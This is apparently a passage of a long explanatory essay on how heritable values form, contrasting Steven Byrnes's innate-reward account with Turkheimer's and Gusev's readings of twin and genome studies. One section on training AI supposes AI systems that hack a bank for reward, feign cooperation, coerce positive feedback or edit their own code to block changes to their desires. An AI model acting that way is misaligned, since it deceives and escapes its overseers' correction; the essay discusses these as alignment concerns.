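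Byrnes accepts that some things people learn early in life are hard to change. Regional accents usually last a lifetime, and childhood phobias can persist. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) he suggests how a phobia might sustain itself. The brain learns to predict its own alarm at spiders, and that prediction triggers the alarm. Even a harmless spider is then frightening, which seems to confirm the prediction. The fear can survive thousands of such encounters, and removing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

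### What parents can and can't do

Even during childhood, parents control little of what rewards a child. Suppose a child enjoys defiant thoughts. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* compares that enjoyment with parental praise. The enjoyment comes immediately with each defiant thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Praise comes a few times a day, from parents who can't see what the child is thinking and may praise a child who has just misbehaved without getting caught. The child may not even like it. (The numbers are only illustrative, and Byrnes says he doesn't know what sort of innate reward would make defiance enjoyable.)

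Byrnes sees parents as people in the environment where a child learns, rather than as the child's trainers. In *Heritability: Five Battles* he argues that children decide, not always consciously, whom to admire and what to copy from them. Toddlers admire their parents and somewhat older children, but by puberty they mostly admire their peers. He also argues that natural selection should have made children hard to indoctrinate, because the genetic interests of parents and children overlap but differ.

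Parents can still introduce options that a child would otherwise never have found. Byrnes's example is Churubusco, a small town in Indiana where about one American in 100,000 lives. People who grew up there are far more likely than other Americans to live there as adults, because they know the place and could easily go back. The same applies to unusual hobbies and obscure careers. A learner can't come to prefer something it has never tried, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call incomplete exploration. By contrast, nearly everyone has tried being dishonest or vain by adulthood, so a parent's example adds little.

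This makes the account easier to test. If Byrnes is right, the home should have its largest lasting effects on whether people take up options they could easily have missed. The Swedish adoptees fit this well, since their adoptive parents affected whether they ran for office. Shared environment also strongly affects whether people go to college, though Byrnes has a simpler explanation for that. Most people decide whether to apply while they live with their parents, who may offer to pay.

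Attitudes to abortion fit Byrnes's account less well. The home had a strong influence on them among the Virginia twins, but few American adults can have missed the arguments on both sides. Parents' tendency to marry people with similar politics may explain some of that influence. Byrnes could also say that the home sets a default, as he does for party and religious affiliation, but then his account would need a way to predict which attitudes people will keep by default and which they will reconsider.

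### Objections to the account

One reader of Byrnes's 2023 post objected that early experience could have lasting effects even if nobody gets stuck. There are so many possible ways to live that someone who starts near some of them may not reach others in a lifetime. Parents and surroundings influence where a person starts, and early steps may fix some things, such as the person's sense of identity.

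Byrnes's own explanation of a birth-order effect supports this objection. In a survey of an online community he belongs to, 72 percent of respondents with exactly one sibling were the older one. He suggests that younger siblings copy their older siblings' more conventional interests, and so may never discover a niche community they would have loved. Because this effect makes siblings differ, a low figure for shared environment doesn't rule it out. Still, it may affect interests more than temperament.

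A larger gap is that nobody has specified a reward function that would make someone like Alice sympathetic to authoritarianism, which Byrnes calls an important open question. He describes part of a possible answer in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), where he imagines a man, Bob, who innately loves the taste of wine. Bob gets excited when other people talk about wine, and this excitement becomes admiration for them. People also have an innate drive to be approved of by those they admire, so Bob comes to take pride in being a wine connoisseur, and a simple inherited taste becomes part of how he sees himself.

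An inherited dislike of disorder could perhaps grow into a political identity in a similar way. The brainstem can detect the taste of wine, but it is much less obvious what it would detect in an argument for strong leaders.

Learning can also produce heritable personalities in other ways. Another reader of the 2023 post pointed out that aggressive people and wild activities are more dangerous to someone who is genetically small and weak. That person might learn to be more anxious even with the same reward function as everyone else. A commenter on *Heritability: Five Battles* suggested that people inherit a tendency to pay attention to snakes and spiders, which gives them more chances to learn to fear these animals. Turner's proposal that people inherit different learning settings would also make personality heritable.

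Byrnes's argument answers the objection that learned values can't be heritable. But like shard theory, his account fits almost any heritability figure, so twin studies give little reason to favor inherited rewards over these alternatives. A more useful study would measure the strength of people's innate drives and test whether differences in those drives correlate with genetic differences and predict values.

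### From raising children to training AI

People who hope to teach good values to an AI sometimes compare the task to raising a child. In a conversation published in January 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander asked the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky whether rewards and punishments might give an AI real values, as they seem to do with children. Yudkowsky answered that children learn morality with the help of evolved machinery, which an AI would not have by default.

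Byrnes holds a similar view, in which the reward function is the crucial machinery. An AI's developers can write its reward function, which parents can't do for a child. This gives developers more power but also lets them make worse mistakes. In *Two subsystems* he imagines researchers who want an AI to increase a bank balance and reward it for doing so. He expects this to work until the AI is capable enough to hack the bank. He also doubts that a good upbringing would be enough if the AI had no innate social drives. He compares such a system to high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer ethical questions correctly but aren't motivated by ethics.

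Byrnes thinks that goals depend on environment as well as on the reward function. He says that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had lived his whole life among the Yanomami of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals. An AI with a good reward function would still need a suitable training environment. But he thinks no realistic environment could make up for a bad enough reward function.

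These claims concern what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical future AI with human-level abilities or better that would learn in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. They are not about today's language models, which get much of their ability by learning to imitate text. Byrnes's July 2026 post on this is titled "LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL". But some of his arguments could extend to future language models, including, he thinks, the warning in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that reward functions based only on outward behavior will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate.

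The weak influence of ordinary parents in twin and adoption studies is poor evidence that an AI's training environment would matter little. Those studies mostly compare ordinary homes, whereas developers can choose nearly everything an AI sees in training and have some ability to inspect its internal workings. The studies are better evidence for the narrower claim that rewarding good behavior may not produce the intended motives.

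The human evidence is also a poor guide to whether early training would last. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* Byrnes separates learning facts from learning desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has a new belief but wants the same things as before. Developers could let an AI go on learning facts while they stopped or limited changes to its desires. He sees serious problems either way:

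- If its desires keep changing, they will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive feedback might learn to force people to give it.
- If its desires stop changing, early ones will last, but which ones it has by then may depend on accidents of training. A concept such as "human flourishing" may also come to mean something different as the AI learns more about the world.

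An AI might also prevent its own desires from changing. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to acquire a desire for them, and an AI that could edit its own code could protect its current desires much more thoroughly. It would often have a reason to, since an AI that stopped wanting something would probably stop working toward it. So even if people usually keep learning, a capable AI might learn and then deliberately block further changes to its desires.

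One commenter on the 2025 post thought that Byrnes overstated the role of innate social drives. Before the 18th century, the commenter wrote, almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. Human genes can't have changed enough since then to explain the change in attitudes, so culture must account for much of it. The commenter also argued that Anthropic's Claude models can already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes's account allows for cultural change, but the slavery example is a good reason to doubt that the right innate drives would reliably produce good values on their own.

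In 2026 Byrnes has worked on what the reward function of a brain-like AGI should contain. He takes human social drives as a starting point, although in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he says that his hypotheses about them still need much more experimental data, especially on how the brain is wired. In the July 2026 notes he considers giving an AGI two of these drives, pleasure in other people's happiness and pleasure in their approval, while leaving out spite. Developers could choose whose approval the AGI would seek, perhaps with software that recognizes particular people on video, whereas parents cannot choose whom their teenagers admire.

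Byrnes worries that an AGI seeking approval would learn to seem honest, which may be easier to learn than honesty. He would therefore also give it an innate dislike of confusion, hoping this would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth, as he thinks it did in him. This is currently his favorite plan, though he expects it to fail.

Byrnes also returns to whether developers should permanently fix an AGI's values. Fixing its opposition to torture, for example, may prevent moral growth and leave it with values that break down as the world changes, but if developers don't fix its values, they can't be sure what it will want later. He leans toward leaving values open to change, as they are in people, and relying on the AGI's foresight to protect the ones it cares about. He had associated limiting changes to desires with making an AGI less ruthless, but now thinks those limits alone lead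 to things like phobias and risk aversion, not kindness.

Byrnes next plans to go through the research on personality and try to explain differences between people by differences in the strength of their innate drives. That would begin to explain how genes influence values, which his account of heritability leaves open. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody yet understands this link in detail.

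## What a heritability figure can show about how values form

Shard theory and Byrnes's account both fit almost any heritability figure. Eric Turkheimer has argued for decades that, more generally, nobody can learn much from a heritability figure about how a human trait develops, because so many different processes would produce the same figure.

### Similar genes, similar people

Turkheimer doesn't dispute the twin findings. He has seen too much twin data to believe that bad methods produced all of it, and he thinks the argument should be about what the similarity of identical twins means. As he told the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, all anyone knows from such studies is that people with more similar genes are more similar in other ways. Picture a graph with genetic similarity along the bottom (0.5 for fraternal twins, 1 for identical twins) and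 the correlation between twins up the side. The line through the two points has a slope of

(rMZ − rDZ) / (1 − 0.5) = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

which is the usual formula for heritability. Nothing in it refers to what any gene does.

Turkheimer (2015), in *Weak Genetic Explanation 17 Years Later*, compares heritability research to a hypothetical study of crime. A researcher could rate how alike every pair of US cities is in population density, latitude, income and so on. If similar cities had similar crime rates, the researcher could report a "demographic influence" on crime without knowing which of these factors mattered or how.

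Turkheimer calls this weak explanation. A strong explanation would trace a trait to known biology, as geneticists can for Huntington's disease. They have only a weak explanation for divorce. People with similar genomes tend to take similar turns at thousands of points in life, so they tend to end up with similar marital histories.

In 2014 Turkheimer and two colleagues turned this into a proposal called the phenotypic null hypothesis. A phenotype is any observable characteristic, such as height, shyness or marital status. A null hypothesis is what researchers assume until they have enough evidence to reject it, usually that there is no effect. But if everything is heritable, zero genetic influence is a poor starting point. Turkheimer and his colleagues proposed assuming instead that genetic variance in personality reflects ordinary psychological and social processes rather than a separate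 mechanism.

Researchers can test part of this by asking whether the same genes, and the same experiences, link traits that tend to occur together, such as anxiety and depression. If genes had separate machinery for personality, traits might group differently in the genetic data than in ordinary questionnaire scores. In a 2000 study by Krueger that Turkheimer cites, the genetic groupings correlated with the ordinary ones at over 0.95, and the groupings for non-shared environment correlated with them at 0.87 or more. These results fit the null hypothesis, but they would also fit an evolved organization of personality that everyone shares, on which both genes and experience act.

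*If everything is genetic then nothing is genetic* argues that the hypothesis is worth taking seriously because heritability passes along chains of causes. Genes affect intelligence, and intelligence affects how long people stay in school, so schooling is heritable. Similarly, a genetic link between intelligence and short-sightedness could arise because clever children read more and strain their eyes, rather than because the two traits share a biological basis. A trait's heritability is therefore no evidence against an ordinary cause such as reading.

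### Effects that pass through other people

The sociologist Christopher Jencks made up an extreme case, which Turkheimer retells in his book. In an imaginary society, people despise red-haired children. Their mothers don't feed them properly, other children bully them and schools discriminate against them, so they grow up with low IQ scores. Genes for red hair would then correlate with IQ, and a twin study would count their effect as part of the heritability of IQ.

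Turkheimer uses this case to show how hard it is to identify causes from genetic correlations. Byrnes says that the red-hair genes do cause the low scores, through other people's behavior. He compares them to a gene that makes people hungry all the time, which causes obesity only where there is plenty to eat. They differ mostly over words, since both agree that the heritability would be real and that it wouldn't show how the genes lead to low scores.

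Values could become heritable in the same way. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that small people learn to be anxious because rough activities are more dangerous to them. Suppose that children differed genetically only in body size. Identical twins are nearly the same size and would learn to be about equally cautious, while fraternal twins would differ more in both. A twin study would find that fearfulness was heritable, and so would an adoption study, because adopted children keep the body size they inherited. If fearful people then came to prize security over adventure, that value would be heritable too, even though the children had no relevant genetic differences in the brain.

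A heritable trait can also have a clear cause in someone's childhood. A commenter on *Heritability: Five Battles* suggested that some people may inherit a tendency to notice spiders. Spider phobias could then be strongly heritable, even if a therapist could often trace one to a particular frightening event and treat it by working on the memory. Byrnes broadly agreed, though he suspects that such therapy works by building new habits of response, whatever first caused the fear.

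### What everyone shares

If everyone inherited the same wish for company, that wish would be innate but not heritable, like having two arms, because heritability concerns only differences between people. The studies Miller cites show that genetic differences affect how religious or conservative people are, but they can't explain why human beings have religion or politics at all.

Studies within one culture also can't detect the effects of what that culture gives everyone. Byrnes points out that our ancestors had breastfed since the Cretaceous, but most American women stopped within a single generation in the mid-20th century. A twin study of mothers at that time might have found that genes helped predict who still breastfed, but it couldn't have detected the change that affected nearly all of them.

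Rare influences are just as hard to detect in these studies. David Burns, a pioneer of cognitive behavioral therapy, says he can often relieve stubborn depression in a single two-hour session. Byrnes finds it plausible that a child adopted by Burns would learn to handle emotions unusually well and keep the skill for life. Almost no parents in twin and adoption studies have Burns's skills, so a shared-environment estimate near zero is no evidence against this. Similarly, adoption from a very poor country into a rich one raises adult IQ, even though home environment has little effect on it within rich countries.

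### The missing heritability

Since the 2000s, geneticists have been able to measure DNA directly. In a genome-wide association study they test up to millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, and estimate how strongly each variant goes with a trait. They can then add up these estimates to make a polygenic score for one person:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is that variant's estimated effect.

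According to Turkheimer's book, which Byrnes quotes at length, the best polygenic scores explain about 40 percent of the variance in height, 15 percent in education, and consistently under 5 percent in personality. Twin studies put the heritability of personality near 0.5. Geneticists call this kind of gap between twin estimates and polygenic scores the missing heritability problem.

Some of what the scores predict isn't an effect of a person's own genes. In an American sample split evenly between Asian and European immigrants, any variant more common among the Asian immigrants would predict the use of chopsticks. Similarly, the half of each parent's variants that a child doesn't inherit still helps predict how long the child will stay in school, probably because the parents' genes affect the home they provide.

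Geneticists can remove much of this by comparing siblings or by controlling for the parents' DNA. In one large study, controlling for parents' DNA cut the share of variance a score explained from 13 to 3 percent for education, but only from 34 to 28 percent for height. Neither method would remove the effect of red hair in Jencks's society, because siblings can differ in hair color.

Personality differs from education here. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. All measured common variants together account for 5 to 15 percent of the variance in personality traits, with a median of about 10 percent. This is an estimate of what an ideal score built from those variants could explain, so a bigger study wouldn't raise it much. Within families,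 the Big Five estimates are only slightly lower or no lower. Byrnes would expect this contrast with education, since the home strongly affects education but has little effect on adult personality.

In September 2026 Schwaba and colleagues published the largest study of this kind so far, with data on neuroticism from over 1.1 million people and on the other four traits from about 600,000. According to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality*, the study confirmed the low figures and found the same genetic effects within families as between strangers. Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, thinks this basically rules out any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality.

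Rare variants were another possible source of the missing share. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared the additive heritability estimated from DNA with an estimate from relatives in the same study. For neuroticism, the estimates were 0.185 from DNA and 0.212 from relatives, a difference well within the margin of error. Across 34 traits, whole-genome data captured about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives.

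Rare variants probably account for little hidden heritability in neuroticism. The estimate from relatives was only about half of what twin studies usually find. Part of that difference may come from the UK Biobank's short, 12-item questionnaire, since a noisier measure lowers heritability. But much of the puzzle now seems to be why identical twins are so much more alike than we would expect from other relatives.

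### Genes that combine

Byrnes thinks the answer for personality is mostly non-additive genetic effects. In his picture, genes first shape a set of underlying traits, and their effects on those traits roughly add up. The traits then combine in complicated ways to produce the outcomes psychologists measure.

Sports injuries are one of his examples. Suppose a thousand genetic variants each make people slightly more fond of thrills, another thousand each make bones slightly weaker, and injuries depend on the two multiplied together. This produces a million interactions between pairs of variants, each far too small for any study to detect. The two sets of genes might never be active in the same cell. Other outcomes have several unrelated causes. One person gets divorced after sleeping around and another after a long depression. Some people seek company to be loved and others to be feared.

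Twin correlations can give a sign of such effects. Take identical twins who correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins who correlate at 0.15. The standard formulas give

A = 2(0.45 − 0.15) = 0.60

C = 2 × 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.15

but the home can't account for less than none of the variance. Now suppose that shared environment is zero, and let D be the non-additive genetic share. Identical twins have all of D in common. Fraternal twins share about half of their variants, and so about a quarter of the pairs of variants that interact. That gives

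A + D = 0.45

A/2 + D/4 = 0.15

Multiplying the second equation by 4 gives 2A + D = 0.60, and subtracting the first leaves A = 0.15 and D = 0.30. Genes now account for 0.45 of the variance instead of 0.60, and a polygenic score could capture only the additive third of that.

This split depends on assuming that shared environment is zero, because two correlations can't determine three unknowns. If shared environment were 0.05 instead, the same correlations would give an additive share of zero and a non-additive share of 0.40. Researchers need data on adoptees or other relatives to choose between these answers.

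Byrnes cites a large study of neuroticism by Finkel and McGue that included relatives other than twins. Identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49, siblings at only 0.07 to 0.14, and parents and children at 0.12 to 0.19. If genetic effects simply added up, the sibling correlation should have been at least 0.21. *Uncovering the complex genetics of human character* likewise concludes from adoption and extended-family studies that most of the heritability of personality probably depends on interactions between genes. The gap between twin studies and other designs in the *Heritability of personality* meta-analysis also suggests such interactions.

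The pooled twin correlations for personality from Polderman and colleagues are 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins, which imply that non-additive effects explain only 0.02 of the variance if shared environment is zero. Byrnes notes that a little shared environment, or parents who resemble each other, can hide non-additive effects by raising the fraternal correlation. But adoption studies find that the home has little effect on personality, and Schwaba and colleagues report that couples are only slightly alike in it. In *The Heritability of Everything*, Turkheimer also criticizes a large twin meta-analysis for counting a study as consistent with additive effects whenever the study couldn't rule them out. By that standard, a study of 20 twin pairs with an identical correlation of 0.7 and a fraternal correlation of 0.2 would have counted as consistent.

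Byrnes also answers three papers that found little sign of non-additive effects:

- Hivert and colleagues (2021) looked mainly at traits that he considers more like height than like divorce, and their estimates were too noisy to settle much.
- Wei and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that they couldn't have detected a huge number of tiny interactions.
- Hill and colleagues (2008) found that twin correlations averaged out to the additive pattern, but the traits they named were again things like height and blood pressure, and individual traits varied widely around the average.

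These replies are fair, but they show only that the papers don't rule out Byrnes's idea. His sports-injury example is also weak, because someone with more thrill-seeking variants would get hurt more often on average, whatever their bones were like, and a polygenic score would pick up that average effect. Multiplying traits together can therefore leave a good deal of additive variance. Byrnes's explanation works better where opposite extremes lead to the same result, as when some people avoid an activity because it bores them and others because it overwhelms them, since the average effects of the genes then largely cancel out.

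### Are the twin estimates too high?

The geneticist Sasha Gusev explains the gap more simply, arguing that twin studies overestimate heritability. In The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, he compares two methods that use chance genetic differences within families. One controls for parents' genomes and mostly excludes interactions between genes. The other uses chance differences in how much DNA siblings share and includes some interactions. If interactions mattered a lot, the sibling method should give higher figures, but both methods averaged about 30 percent. Twin studies of similar traits average 50 to 60 percent.

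However, the two methods covered mostly different traits, and the sibling study left out cognition and behavior. For body mass index, the sibling estimates were higher, at 39 to 55 percent compared with about 30 percent from the other method, and Gusev himself takes this as a sign of interactions. Personality could be another exception. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing* notes that people on both sides think the whole-genome study settled the debate, but disagree about which side won.

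The way people fill in questionnaires may also distort heritability estimates for personality. Nivard suggests that twins may rate themselves as alike for reasons unrelated to genes. Schwaba and colleagues add that relatives may rate themselves by contrast with each other, which could lower the correlation between fraternal twins and make additive genetic effects look non-additive. Two findings suggest that these biases don't fully explain the estimates. Heritability estimates rise when researchers combine ratings from several people, and a 1990 study by Bouchard and colleagues found that identical twins raised apart were almost exactly as similar in personality as those raised together.

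Turkheimer agrees with Gusev that twin estimates were almost certainly too high. But he also thinks identical twins are more alike than a straight line through all other relatives would predict. He declines to call this gene interaction, because nobody has observed the interactions. He says only that the relationship between genetic and personal similarity is not a straight line, and that having the same genome may make people much more alike than any lesser genetic similarity does.

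Turkheimer doubts that anyone will break this down into separate causes. His slides include an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, in which a mother rewards her son with ice cream for eating his spinach. The boy might grow up to love or hate spinach, ice cream, or his mother. Turkheimer thinks the effects of genes, like those of rewards, depend on too much else to add up to a theory.

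Byrnes thinks Turkheimer is giving up too soon. If development were as chaotic as Turkheimer suggests, identical twins raised in different cities should not turn out so alike. Byrnes also objects to Turkheimer's remark that perhaps 5 percent of the differences among his own three children come from their genes. Byrnes says that if they had been identical triplets, they would have been much more alike, not just slightly more. He seems right about that, but genes can have a large total effect even if Turkheimer is right to doubt that we can identify the individual effects that make it up.

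In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer uses the term "mechanism gap" for the lack of any known route from genetic differences to behavioral ones. He considers this gap more important than the size of the heritability estimate. Even if geneticists agreed that the heritability of conservatism was exactly 0.30, they would still not know what people inherit that makes them more likely to be conservative.

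### Four explanations compared

People might inherit different innate rewards, as Byrnes proposes, or different learning settings, as Turner does. They might inherit variants of specific evolved adaptations, which is closer to Miller's view. Or they might inherit bodies and abilities that change what happens to them. On all four explanations, identical twins should hold more similar values than fraternal twins, even if they grow up apart, and ordinary differences between homes could matter little. All four can also produce non-additive effects and a heritability that rises with age. We therefore can't use twin correlations for a single value to distinguish between them. The table lists further predictions that each explanation makes.

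| What people inherit | What else should be true | Could twin data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Innate rewards of different strengths | Early differences in particular drives predict particular later values | Yes, if researchers also measure the drives |
| Different learning settings | Differences in how people learn go with differences in many values | Yes, if the twins also do learning tasks |
| Variants of specific adaptations | The value develops even without the experiences that could teach it | Very little, since most twins have had those experiences |
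| Bodies or abilities that change experience | The genetic link weakens when people's treatment or opportunities change | Yes, by comparing different societies or periods |

DNA studies offer some early hints. Schwaba and colleagues describe two genes, CADM2 and FOXP2, that are associated with personality and help change connections between neurons, especially in the frontal cortex and striatum. They suggest that these genes may affect how people learn from rewards. This seems closest to Turner's learning settings, though two genes out of thousands are weak evidence. People with a genetic profile for openness also tended to have moved to cosmopolitan neighborhoods by midlife, where they might become even more open. Byrnes would expect people to seek surroundings that suit their innate rewards, but the other explanations allow for this too.

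Identical twins who differ can be more informative than those who match. They sometimes differ in size for reasons other than genes, such as illness. If the experience of being small makes people fearful, the smaller twin should on average be more fearful. Similarly, if an innate drive leads to a value, the twin whose drive is stronger by chance should hold the value more strongly. Such comparisons are difficult because identical twins differ so little that measurement errors can obscure the real differences. Researchers can measure height accurately enough for this, but they don't yet have a comparable measure of how rewarding someone finds approval.
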